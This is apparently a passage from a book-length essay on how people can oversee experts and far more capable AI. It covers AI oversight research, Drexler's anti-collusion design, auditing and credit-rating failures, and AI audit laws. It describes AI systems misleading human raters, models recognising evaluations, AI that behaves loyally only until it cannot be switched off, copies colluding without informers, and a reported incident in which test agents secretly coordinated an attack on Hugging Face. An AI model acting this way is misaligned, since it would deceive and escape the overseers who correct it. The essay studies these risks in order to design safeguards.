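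In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2025), Wen and colleagues trained language models to win human approval, much as developers train chatbots. They gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was correct. The training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. People accepted wrong answers about 24 percentage points more often on questions about long texts and 18 points more often on programming problems. More time to check would probably have helped, but people who rely on an AI for most things will not check most answers for long.

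Automatic checks have a similar weakness. In 2026 METR asked people who maintain software projects to review AI-written changes that had passed a standard set of tests. They would have rejected roughly half. The tests showed that the program ran, but the maintainers could also judge whether the new code was sound enough to keep. If an AI writes code that no human can assess, people can judge it only by tests.

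One answer is to have trusted, weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied how well this might work as the gap in ability grows. They used four games, including one in which the supervisor looks for a hidden flaw in computer code, and rated ability with a system like the one used in chess. At a gap of 400 points, where the weaker chess player would expect to score about 9 per cent, they estimated that supervision would succeed 52 per cent of the time in a debate game and 10 per cent in the code game. The games are small and the estimates depend on a model of how ability grows, but they suggest that a weaker judge does much better when two sides argue in front of it than when it has to find a flaw alone.

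Scoring an AI may also encourage it to do what the surgeons did. A more capable AI would probably find more ways to improve its score without improving its work, and people would notice fewer of them. It might also keep the records used to score it. Unlike a human pilot, an AI would not share its passengers' fate in a crash, because its copies would go on flying other planes.

### A good record and a new situation

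A long run of good results is still useful evidence when the next task resembles the previous ones. If an AI has done 300 similar tasks without a failure, people can be about 95 per cent confident that it fails at fewer than one in a hundred such tasks. This estimate does not apply to a new kind of task.

The American space shuttle had flown 24 missions without losing a crew when Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986. The air at launch was about 15 degrees Fahrenheit colder than at any previous launch, and the cold had stiffened the rubber seals in a booster rocket. The 24 successes gave little warning of the danger, but the night before, engineers at the company that built the boosters had advised against the launch because they had studied damaged seals from earlier flights and knew something about how cold affects rubber.

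For an AI that serves people, the new situation might be its first chance to disobey them safely. Suppose people put the chance at one in ten that an AI will serve them only while they can switch it off. While they still can, such an AI will do exactly what a loyal one would, if it is capable enough not to slip. Every good result is equally likely from either kind, so a million good results leave the chance at one in ten. Good results also can't show whether a general is loyal if he has never had the opportunity to stage a coup, although a general would also need soldiers who will follow him.

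Airlines use simulators to rehearse rare emergencies with pilots, and AI developers likewise stage situations in which a system seems able to misbehave unobserved. These tests give useful evidence as long as the system cannot tell them from real use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which leading models read transcripts of tests and of ordinary use. Given one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with about 92 per cent for people. An AI more capable than any human would presumably do better still.

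## Rival experts and the option to leave

A patient who cannot judge his dentist's work can ask another dentist about it or switch dentists, because many people practise dentistry. A dentist is also a layperson in almost every other field. These two facts limit the power of human experts, but a far more capable AI might have no rival experts and might not be limited to one field.

### Divided by field

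A surgeon who flies to a conference depends on the pilot as completely as her patients depend on her. She also needs engineers to keep the lights on in her operating theatre, a bank to look after her savings and police officers to protect her house. If she wanted to use her patients' dependence on her to take control of the hospital's money, she would need help from accountants and lawyers, who have no particular reason to give it and whose work she cannot do herself.

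Doctors' limited expertise outside medicine helps explain why their power in America stayed mostly within it. A patient who depended heavily enough on his doctor might sign over his company to her, but she would not know how to run it.

Weber described the same division inside the state. In the chapter that *Theoretical Genealogies* reprints, he compares the individual official to a small cog in a machine that normally only the people at the top can start or stop. But Weber also thought that such a machine works for anyone who gains control of it. An occupying army can keep a country's officials at their desks and replace only the few at the top. Dividing expertise by field therefore protects people much better from a single specialist than from whoever directs all the specialists.

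### A second opinion

The Swiss study, in which 50 of 180 dentists recommended needless fillings for the same tooth decay, shows how much a second opinion can help. If the patient had picked two of these dentists at random and agreed to a filling only if both advised one, he would have had needless treatment about one time in thirteen, instead of more than one time in four. In another 40 per cent of cases the two dentists would have disagreed, so he would at least have known that the first answer was doubtful.

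The rule can leave real decay untreated. If each dentist independently misses it one time in ten, a patient with a decayed tooth who waits for two dentists to agree will go untreated 19 per cent of the time. A second opinion also takes money and time, and a woman in labour does not have time to get one.

A second opinion also helps little if both dentists make the same mistakes for the same reasons. If both learned to read X-rays from the same faulty textbook, the second is likely to repeat the first one's mistakes.

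Leaving an expert takes less knowledge than judging her, but the client still has to know when to leave. In Dulleck and colleagues' laboratory market, choice alone did not get buyers better treatment. Second opinions and exit therefore work best together, because the client can learn from a second opinion that something is wrong and then leave.

### Weber's councils

A king could not switch to another civil service. Weber thought rulers therefore looked for a way to use experts' knowledge without handing power to them, and found it in permanent councils, which were typical of the early absolute monarchies. The responsible expert submitted a position paper, the other members gave reasoned votes, and the ruler approved or rejected the result by edict. The ruler kept "one expert in check by others". He also hoped that the slow procedure would give him a full picture and stop any single adviser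 from pushing him into an arbitrary decision.

Weber would not say in general how well councils worked, but he did explain why they declined. Governments came to need quick, unambiguous decisions, and once parliaments and outside critics were examining policy, a ruler gained more from a united administration than from thorough debate within it. Because councils are slow, a ruler in a hurry will be tempted to give them up.

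The Roman Senate and the Council of Venice belonged to an older type of council, made up of elders and notables instead of trained specialists. Weber says that such councils began by advising the ruler but often usurped real power, because rulers came and went while the council remained. A permanent council of AI systems advising elected leaders would create the same problem, since the leaders would change every few years while the systems accumulated knowledge of how the government worked.

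### What rivals reveal to a judge who knows nothing

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, by the economists Milgrom and Roberts (1986), examines the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts. They assumed that the facts are verifiable, so a party can withhold a fact but cannot make one up.

Suppose a patient sues his surgeon, and a judge who knows no medicine has to set the damages. He starts at £50,000. Four facts bear on the case, and both sides know all of them and can prove any of them:

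- The surgeon skipped a test, which adds £30,000.
- The patient concealed a heart condition, which takes off £20,000.
- He ignored advice to rest, which takes off £10,000.
- He lost more earnings than the court first assumed, which adds £5,000.

A judge who knew everything would award £55,000. If only the patient's side spoke, it would prove the two facts that help the patient, and a trusting judge would award £85,000. If only the surgeon's side spoke, the judge would award £20,000. When both speak, he reaches £55,000, because every fact helps one side, and that side proves it. He doesn't have to know which facts to ask about, or even suspect that anyone is hiding something.

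A shrewd and well-informed judge might need to hear only from the surgeon. If he knew that she kept a record of every test and would produce it if it helped her, he could count its absence against her. Milgrom and Roberts found that such a decision-maker may not need competition between the parties. Competition is not generally enough for a naive or poorly informed decision-maker, but it can make up for his ignorance if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed or if he is trying to serve their welfare.

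The example works only if all its assumptions hold. If the surgeon's side could invent a convincing fact worth £40,000, the award would fall to £15,000. If surgeon and patient had cheated an insurer together, neither would mention it. And nobody can reveal a fact that neither side knows.

Public arguments about science often fail on the first count. *Merchants of Doubt* recounts how Frederick Seitz, a distinguished physicist who consulted for the tobacco industry and later the fossil fuel industry, argued against regulating second-hand smoke and greenhouse gases. After a newspaper published Seitz's attack on the climate scientist Benjamin Santer, Santer and 40 colleagues sent it a sharp rebuttal. The editors cut the rebuttal heavily and removed the 40 other names, so Santer seemed to be defending himself alone. Most readers could not follow the dispute and thought both sides had equally good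 claims. That doubt was enough for opponents of regulation, who did not need to win the argument.

### Two experts with the same bias

Experts often give advice that the client cannot verify at all. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) studies this harder case, with experts who know the truth exactly, can claim anything without penalty, and want the client to do something other than what is best for him. A single expert withholds a great deal. If two experts are biased in the same direction, the client does just as well by asking only the less biased one. If they are biased in opposite directions, he always gains by asking both, and allowing rebuttal can bring out the whole truth.

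A patient deciding whether to have an operation should therefore choose his second adviser carefully. Two surgeons who are paid per operation both lean towards operating. A physician paid a fixed sum per patient by a health maintenance organisation may lean towards doing too little, so his opinion adds more to the first surgeon's than a second surgeon's would. My calculation about the dentists was too optimistic because I assumed that they differed in their mistakes and temptations. If all 180 had given in to the same temptation, the patient would have learned nothing from a second visit.

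Rivals may also agree on a story before they meet the client. Vaccari (2022), in *Efficient Communication in Organizations*, looked for an arrangement that would still work if they did. In his model the client chooses between two options, and experts can lie, but bigger lies carry bigger penalties. Questioning several experts in private works only if they can't talk to one another beforehand. Experts with similar interests can coordinate even when they speak in public. The only simple arrangement that both keeps experts honest and withstands collusion is for the client to hear experts with opposed interests in public, one after the other.

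Suppose a surgeon who wants to operate speaks first, and a physician who prefers to wait then responds. Her recommendation determines how strong a case he has to make. The patient sides with him only if his case is so strong that making it would be worth the effort to him only if waiting really was better. So the physician gains nothing by arguing against a sound operation, nor does the surgeon by recommending a bad one.

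Vaccari's experts can discuss their plans but cannot make binding promises to each other. His result also depends on experts being penalized for lying. Without that penalty, the client would learn nothing whenever all the experts wanted the option that was worse for him.

### Peer checks

The judge could add up the damages himself, but he needed another surgeon to tell him that a competent surgeon would have done the missing test. Most safeguards that appear to let laypeople control experts likewise depend on the expert's peers, such as a second doctor, a licensing board or a team of accident investigators. The layperson makes the final decision but relies on a peer's judgment of the expert's work.

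An expert can check the work of a somewhat more skilled peer, because finding a flaw in finished work is often easier than doing the work well. A retired surgeon can spot a badly closed wound even if her hands now shake. But the gap in skill probably cannot be very wide, since outmatched supervisors did poorly in Engels and colleagues' code game.

The checker's interests matter as much as her ability. She is less useful if she earns her living by pleasing the people she judges, as some auditors do. The layperson must also be able to tell who is qualified to check, which usually means relying on credentials that other experts awarded.

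No human could check a far more capable AI as a peer, so people would have to judge it by its results or find another AI to check it.

### One system in every field

A surgeon who wanted to take over the hospital would have to persuade other specialists to join her, and any of them could refuse or report her. A single AI could do the work of the surgeon, the accountant, the lawyer and the police officer, and if it already did, it would have no other specialists to persuade.

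People could try to preserve the division by giving each field its own AI system. The engineer K. Eric Drexler has proposed dividing AI into many specialised services in roughly this way. One objection is that the separate systems will either be too limited to matter or include one that is generally intelligent, with all the dangers people hoped to avoid. In a comment collected in *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, Drexler replied that his argument about preventing collusion does not assume any limit on the systems' intelligence.

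If one AI can do the work of several kinds of expert, people have to keep those jobs separate by assigning roles, and somebody has to enforce them. A surgeon stays out of the cockpit because she cannot fly, but an AI that could do both jobs would stay out only as long as the rule against it remained in force.

### Drexler's case for AIs checking AIs

Drexler thinks rivalry within a field can survive even if humans fall far behind AI in ability. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he argues that people can get reliable answers from systems they do not trust by arranging them to make collusion difficult.

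He would organise AI much like a large firm, with no single system controlling the whole process. Several systems compete to propose plans and to criticise them. People choose a plan, with advice from other systems that compete to point out its problems. Specialised agents carry it out in small steps, while separate systems check that the work stays legal, on schedule and within budget, and report to people.

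Drexler lists the conditions that make collusion easy or hard, and argues that good engineering favours the hard ones anyway.

| | Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when | Why designers might want the harder condition anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Few systems have to take part | Many have to take part | Competing proposals produce better answers |
| Informers | The plot can survive one | One informer ruins the plot | Varied critics catch more bad answers |
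| Similarity | Systems share a history and aims | They have different histories and opposed aims | Proposing and criticising are opposed tasks |
| Communication | Any system can reach any other | Information flows through a few controlled channels | Fewer links mean fewer unwanted effects |
| Repetition | Systems meet often and see one another's moves | Each decision stands alone | A fixed model with no memory of earlier tasks gives steadier results |
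| Shared knowledge | All of them know the conditions above | Each knows little about its situation | Training gives each system only what its task requires |

A simple calculation shows why a plot is harder to sustain when more systems could inform on it. Suppose 20 systems could deceive people together. Success is worth 10 to each of them, but a single informer ruins the plot, and informing is worth 3 to the informer. A system does better by joining than by informing only if it thinks the chance that all 19 others will keep quiet is above 30 per cent. If the others decide independently, each must be about 94 per cent likely to keep quiet. If the plot had only one other member, that system would need to be only about 30 per cent likely to keep quiet.

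Sceptics reply that systems much cleverer than their designers may find a way to cooperate that the designers overlooked. All 20 have a strong reason to look for such a way if they would be better off with people out of the way. For example, they might predict one another's choices well enough to know that nobody will inform. Copies of one model might not need to predict, because each could expect the others to decide as it does. The chance that nobody informs would then be near 100 per cent, however many copies took part.

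### Are the rivals really different?

AI systems can make the same mistakes without coordinating. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) introduced a measure of how similar two language models' mistakes are. It corrects for the agreement expected by chance, because two accurate models often agree just by being right. The researchers found that models' mistakes were becoming more similar as the models grew more capable, and that a model asked to judge others' answers gave higher scores to models similar to itself.

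If two equally good models are each wrong one time in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong about one time in a hundred. If they always make the same mistakes, both will be wrong one time in ten, and using one to check the other achieves nothing. The models in this research date from early 2025 or before, and developers could deliberately train a checker on different data or by a different method. But the trend is away from the diverse systems Drexler hopes for, and customers who buy the best models available will not reverse it.

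The number of suppliers also limits diversity. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes a proposal to spread data centres and parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries and to keep the most advanced AI available to many parties. This would make it harder for one government or company to cut everyone else off. It would not by itself provide second opinions, since a thousand hospitals could still all use one model. To be able to leave, a hospital needs another supplier with a different model, and it must keep its records and procedures in a form that model can use.

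### When AI systems cooperated without permission

Drexler assumes that developers can control what information AI systems receive. That control failed in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large number of AI agents that it meant to keep apart. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them discovered a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Some agents risked failing their own task to gather information for the group.

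These agents resembled one another more than Drexler would want. They came from a small number of models, many shared the problem of having an impossible task, and OpenAI had not set them to criticise one another. Their cooperation is good evidence against relying on large numbers or isolation to prevent it, but much weaker evidence about systems that developers have trained to oppose one another.

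The agents did not all behave alike, and they sometimes came into conflict. Readers discussing the report under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* pointed out one agent that judged the activity malicious and stayed out of it. But staying out does not stop the other agents, and Drexler's scheme needs an agent that tells people about such activity.

The investigation also depended on AI. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI with more than a thousand very long transcripts, far more than they could read. METR says that they had to leave much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents". They used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that was also among those in the test. They disclosed this limitation and checked what they could, but people judging a far more capable AI would depend much more heavily on models related to it.

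Opposed training might still make rival AIs useful. If one system finds a flaw in another's bridge design, engineers may be able to confirm it by running a simulation or testing a part, even if they could not have found the flaw themselves. Such a flaw is close to the verifiable facts of Milgrom and Roberts. Rival AIs are less useful for claims that nobody can test, such as a prediction of how a pension reform will turn out in 40 years.

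Two AI systems that compete over bridge designs may still agree about other things. Both might prefer that people stop reviewing designs, or give AI systems more control over construction. On those questions they would be like Krishna and Morgan's two experts with the same bias, and asking the second would add nothing. People would need an adviser that did not share those preferences, and if every adviser were an AI, they might be unable to tell whether they had found one.

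## Auditors and credit rating agencies

Competition between experts protects a patient who asks two dentists about a tooth, because he chooses both dentists and hears both answers. It can harm the people who rely on the experts when the party being judged chooses the experts and decides which answers other people hear.

An auditor examines a company's accounts and reports whether they give a fair picture of its finances. A credit rating agency grades bonds, which are loans that investors can buy and sell, by how likely the borrower is to repay. Triple-A is the top grade, and bonds above a certain grade count as "investment grade". It is mainly investors and lenders who rely on these verdicts, but the company being judged pays for them and usually chooses who gives them.

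It makes some sense for companies to pay the auditors and rating agencies that assess them. Lenders charge more to a company whose accounts they distrust, so an honest company gains from hiring a strict auditor. Investors are hard to charge for ratings, because anyone who buys a rating can pass it on. Rating agencies used to sell their ratings to investors, but since the 1970s they have been paid by issuers, the companies and banks that sell bonds.

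### Shopping for the best rating

Published ratings can be misleading even when the agencies are honest. In Skreta and Veldkamp's model (*Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, 2008), every agency gives an unbiased estimate, but the issuer can collect several and publish only the most favourable.

Suppose the true quality of a bond is 50, and each of three raters independently reports either 40 or 60 with equal chance. If the issuer publishes only the highest score, it publishes a 60 unless all three raters report 40, which happens one time in eight. The expected published score is therefore 7/8 × 60 + 1/8 × 40 = 57.5. None of the raters has lied, and if the issuer had to publish all three scores, they would average 50.

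With *n* raters and an error of *e* points, the expected published score is 50 + *e* × (1 − 1/2ⁿ⁻¹).

| Raters the issuer asks | Expected score, errors of 1 point | Expected score, errors of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 50.5 | 55 |
| 3 | 50.75 | 57.5 |
| 5 | 50.9 | 59.4 |

More raters make the published score worse, the opposite of what happened with the dentists. The size of the errors matters even more. Skreta and Veldkamp use this to explain why nobody noticed much bias for decades, although issuers were paying all along. Raters mostly agree about simple bonds, so issuers gain little by shopping for the best rating, but raters disagree about complicated ones. An investor used to simple bonds who took off 0.75 points for shopping would overpay by 6.75 points once the errors grew tenfold.

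Tom McGuire, a former Moody's executive whom Skreta and Veldkamp quote, described a cruder version. "The banks pay only if [the ratings agency] delivers the desired rating," he said, and a bank that disagreed with Moody's could try a competitor. This also gives the raters a reason to stop being honest.

Skreta and Veldkamp find that having investors order the ratings would reduce the bias but could destroy the market for information, leaving investors with no ratings.

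### Ratings that the law requires

The law professor Frank Partnoy argued in 1999 that customers could not punish bad credit ratings by not buying them, as they normally would with a bad product, because American law had made people need ratings. In 1936 bank regulators barred banks from buying bonds rated below investment grade in the rating manuals. From 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission used the ratings of agencies it recognised to set how much capital brokers had to hold. Similar rules for insurers and money-market funds followed.

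Partnoy says that credit rating agencies sell a "regulatory license". If an insurer may hold only investment-grade bonds, its manager cannot buy an unrated bond even if she thinks ratings are worthless, so the issuer still has to pay for a rating. The agency's income then depends more on being a recognised agency than on being right. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) rated the energy company Enron investment grade until four days before it went bankrupt in 2001, and both continued to prosper.

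In 2010 Congress told federal agencies to take credit ratings out of their rules. Moody's, S&P and Fitch still issue the great majority of ratings, so legal rules were probably not the only source of demand. Many investment funds promise their clients to hold only bonds with certain ratings, and these promises can create demand for ratings just as regulations do.

### When a third agency grew

Moody's and S&P dominated credit rating for most of the twentieth century, and critics often called for more competition. Fitch's growth into a serious third agency let researchers study the effects of competition. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011), Becker and Milbourn used differences in Fitch's market share across industries and over time to study how ratings from Moody's and S&P changed as Fitch gained market share.

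Those ratings got worse in three ways: they rose, they corresponded less closely to bond yields, and they became worse at predicting which borrowers would default. Bond yields are the returns investors demand for holding a bond, so they reflect investors' own view of the risk.

But Fitch may have grown fastest in industries whose ratings were going to change anyway. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) corrected for this when it re-examined the corporate bond market and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* studied ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016 and found that Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after DBRS, a smaller agency, did. It also found that pressure from regulators weakened the agencies' tendency to inflate ratings to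 win business.

The evidence that competition makes ordinary corporate ratings less accurate is suggestive at best. This is roughly what one would expect from the model of ratings shopping, since most corporate bonds are simple enough for raters to agree on.

### Mortgage securities before 2008

Banks made complex securities out of home loans by pooling thousands of mortgages and selling claims on the repayments in layers. Investors in the top layer were paid first, so they lost money only if a great many borrowers defaulted. A bank could therefore turn a pool of risky loans into securities that were mostly triple-A, provided the raters accepted that the borrowers would not all default together.

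The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its triple-A rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Only six American companies had that rating in early 2010. Moody's revenue from rating complex products of this kind grew from $199 million in 2000 to $887 million in 2006, when it made up 44 per cent of the firm's income. Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006.

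If issuers were only shopping for ratings, a security with two triple-A ratings should be safer than one with a single triple-A rating, because the issuer of the single-rated security may have hidden a worse grade. The economists John Griffin, Jordan Nickerson and Dragon Tang tested this in 2013 on collateralised debt obligations, which are securities built from pools of other debts, often mortgage securities. Those rated triple-A by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated triple-A by only one of them. Griffin and his co-authors concluded that the agencies were catering to issuers. When one agency's method produced a more generous result, the stricter agency tended to raise its own to match, so investors who insisted on two ratings got little protection from the second.

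Some of the failure was honest error. The agencies' models underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the whole country at once, and many people who were not selling anything made the same mistake. But a rater who earns more by being optimistic has little reason to look for such an error.

Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes Raymond McDaniel, then chief executive of Moody's, telling his board in 2007 that ratings quality has "surprisingly few friends" because issuers want high ratings and investors do not want downgrades. An investor who already owns a bond loses money when its rating falls, so even the people who rely on the raters may not want accurate ratings.

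### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron hid much of its debt in partnerships that it kept off its books. Its auditor was Arthur Andersen, one of the five firms that audited nearly all large American companies. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen's partners met in February 2001 to discuss whether to keep such a risky client, noted that the fees might reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. Shortly afterwards Enron complained about Carl Bass, an Andersen accounting specialist who had objected to some of the company's methods, and Andersen took him off Enron matters.

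Andersen had four large rivals, but they didn't help investors, because only Enron could switch auditors. If anything, the rivals made Enron's complaint more effective, because it could move to one of them.

Andersen took in about $9 billion a year worldwide, and Enron's fees were well under one per cent of that, so a firm acting in its own interest should have given them up to protect its reputation. The explanation may be that Enron's fees mattered more to some people at Andersen than the firm's reputation did. David Duncan, the partner in charge of the Enron audit, had built his career on that one client. Keeping Enron happy could be good for him even if it was a terrible risk for Andersen's other 85,000 staff.

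After Andersen employees shredded Enron documents, a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it stopped auditing public companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. Andersen's clients moved to the four remaining large accounting firms. In 2003 the US General Accounting Office, the investigative arm of Congress, found that these four audited 78 per cent of American public companies, and that those companies made 99 per cent of all public company sales.

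This left a large company with few choices of auditor. An auditor cannot properly audit a firm to which it sells certain other services, so a bank that bought consulting from two of the four might have only two left to choose from. It also left the government with less power over the auditors. When KPMG, one of the four, admitted in 2005 that it had helped clients evade tax, prosecutors accepted $456 million instead of taking the firm to trial. Many observers thought the fear of being left with only three firms was part of the reason.

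In 2002, Congress also gave the task of hiring the auditor to directors who are independent of the company's managers, banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and created a board to inspect audit firms. The company still pays its auditor, though, and an experiment in India went much further.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Some factories in the Indian state of Gujarat must have an outside auditor measure their pollution and report the results to the state regulator. The factories used to choose and pay these auditors themselves. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that tested a different system with 473 factories.

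In the existing system, auditors typically reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figure was above it. They reported that 7 per cent of factories broke the limit for particulates, the soot and dust from chimneys. Independent technicians measured the same factories and found that 59 per cent did.

The researchers assigned about half the factories at random to a new system, which made several changes together:

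- A random draw decided which auditor went to which factory.
- Auditors got a fixed fee from a central fund, set high enough to cover the cost of doing the job properly.
- Independent technicians went back and repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors also earned more when their readings were closer to the technicians'.

Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit. The factories then cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator once it knew how much they polluted.

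Some auditors worked in both systems at once. They reported more truthfully under the new rules while still skewing readings in factories' favor under the old ones, so the improvement came from changed incentives rather than more honest auditors. Factories could no longer rehire auditors for being lenient, and repeat measurements added a risk of being caught.

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so the main result doesn't show how much each contributed. The package also relied on the regulator already being willing to run it and act on the reports, and on a second technician being able to get a true reading with a probe in the same chimney.

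### Who checks the AI developers?

Governments and companies are now building an auditing business for AI. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* predicts that AI auditors will act like financial accounting firms. Those firms have a mixed record, since Arthur Andersen approved Enron's misleading accounts.

Illinois was the first American state to require such audits. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. From January 2028, each must hire an outside auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill.

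The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the Act, which includes following a safety framework that the company writes for itself. A company could therefore pass by writing weak promises and keeping them. If it skips the audit, the penalty is at most $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

The Act addresses the most obvious conflict of interest. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and that the developer may not make payment depend on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can switch to another the next year, so an auditor who wants to be rehired has the same reason to be lenient as the auditors in Gujarat did. Levi and colleagues sensibly suggest that developers try out an audit before the law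 requires one, to find and fix problems early. However, a developer that held trials with several auditors would also learn which was the most lenient.

TechNet, an association of technology executives, objected that the bill would make private firms judge safety without any national standards, and called these judgements "highly subjective" (CBS News, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*). TechNet presumably meant this as an argument against audits, but under Skreta and Veldkamp's model it is a reason to take the choice of auditor away from the developer, because shopping for a favourable opinion is most profitable when competent judges disagree.

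California has concentrated on who may call themselves an auditor, through two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state from 2029 and forbids them to evaluate their own earlier work. SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary grade, the independent verification organisation, whose approval the state can suspend or withdraw. An executive order later that month sped up work on both laws, so the criteria for the higher grade are due by May 2027 (Mondaq, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*).

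Neither law requires developers to have an audit. SB 813 lets the assessed company pay the verifier at market rates as long as the fee does not depend on the result (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). If someone sues a developer over harm from its model, an audit that meets the state's standards is relevant to the case but does not settle it. This is a mild form of Partnoy's license, because companies will have a reason to buy the certificate that has little to do with whether the auditor found anything.

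The federal arrangement is weaker still. On 29 September, President Donald Trump announced an accord with leading technology companies, which CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* describes as a voluntary agreement to "self-police". Its terms are internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

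The companies have also made their own promises. In September Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same (ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, 2026). In November OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its evaluators. The evaluators can see unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the engineers (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.

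This is far more than most outsiders have ever had, and OpenAI decides who gets it. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reported that Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that they will be invited back. METR's openly critical inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face used about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI supplied free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). A smaller or poorer evaluator could not have repeated the work without OpenAI's help, though nobody has shown that the free computing softened METR's findings.

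New York's state-run AI testing programme at Binghamton University draws on more than 80 scientists and a publicly backed computing centre, so AI companies neither choose nor pay the testers. But the scientists can study only what the companies make public (Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*).

| Arrangement | Who picks the checker | What the checker can see |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | The developer | Everything reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules |
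| California SB 813 | The developer, if it wants an audit | Whatever the developer agrees to show |
| OpenAI's evaluators | OpenAI | Unreleased models, code and training data |
| New York's programme | The state | What companies publish |
| California's November proposals | Possibly the state | Tests at every stage from training to use |

The last row comes closest to Gujarat. On 18 November a panel convened by Newsom recommended that the state set baseline safety standards and make independent testing compulsory (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)). CalMatters reports that the panel also asked the state to consider assigning auditors itself, so that companies would no longer hire their own. These are still proposals. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Newsom leaves office in January. The Federation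 of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) similarly proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators.

The state can assign evaluators only if there are enough of them. Latham & Watkins expect few at first, since accounting firms may not understand AI safety and safety researchers may never have done an audit. With only four or five qualified firms, the state would be unable to strike one off without damaging the whole system, much like prosecutors in the KPMG case.

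### Would the Gujarat reform work on a far more capable AI?

Much of it would not require anybody to understand the AI. People can draw lots to decide who checks what, and pay the checkers a flat fee from a public fund. If people run the lottery themselves with numbered balls, it is just as safe against a more capable opponent. This is an advantage over the many other safeguards that need checking by an expert's peers.

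Repeat measurements would be hard to carry over to AI. In Gujarat, a technician could measure the true level of soot, and the auditor knew that this was possible. No comparable measurement can show whether a far more capable AI will stay loyal once people can no longer switch it off. A second evaluator could only repeat the first one's tests, and auditors whose pay depended on agreeing with the second evaluator would learn to predict its opinion rather than find out whether the AI is loyal.

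AI auditors would also make shopping easier. A bank that wanted a fifth rating had to pay a fifth agency, but a developer could run a thousand AI auditors overnight, or a thousand versions of one test, and publish the best result. By the formula above, ten honest auditors with errors of 10 points are enough to push the expected score to 59.98, almost the highest it can go. The remedy is the same as for the bond. Developers would have to register every evaluation with the state before running it and publish all the results, as medical researchers increasingly do with drug trials. Somebody would have to make sure that no unregistered tests took place, but checking records and computers is easier than determining whether the AI is safe.

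All these systems depend on someone wanting a true answer, as the regulator did in Gujarat. A country that ran its hospitals and power stations on one AI system would be more like the investor who already owns the bond. Accepting an auditor's report that the AI could not be trusted would mean giving up services the government had no other way to provide, so it might well prefer to appoint a different auditor.

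## Pay, contracts and liability

The auditors in Gujarat became more truthful after researchers changed their pay and began to check their readings. Ordinary clients cannot redesign a profession, but they can decide how to pay an expert and sue her if she harms them. Economists study such arrangements as a relationship between a principal, who delegates a task, and an agent, who carries it out.

### Paying for work the client cannot see

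Suppose a client hires a lawyer to fight a case. He can see whether she wins, but not how carefully she prepares. Her chance of winning is 0.8 if she prepares carefully and 0.5 if she does the minimum. Careful preparation takes time and trouble that she values at £30,000. She has no savings, so the worst the client can do is pay her nothing.

A fixed fee gives her no reason to prepare, because she gets it either way. The client can instead promise her a bonus, *b*, for winning. She will then prepare only if

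0.8*b* − 30 ≥ 0.5*b*

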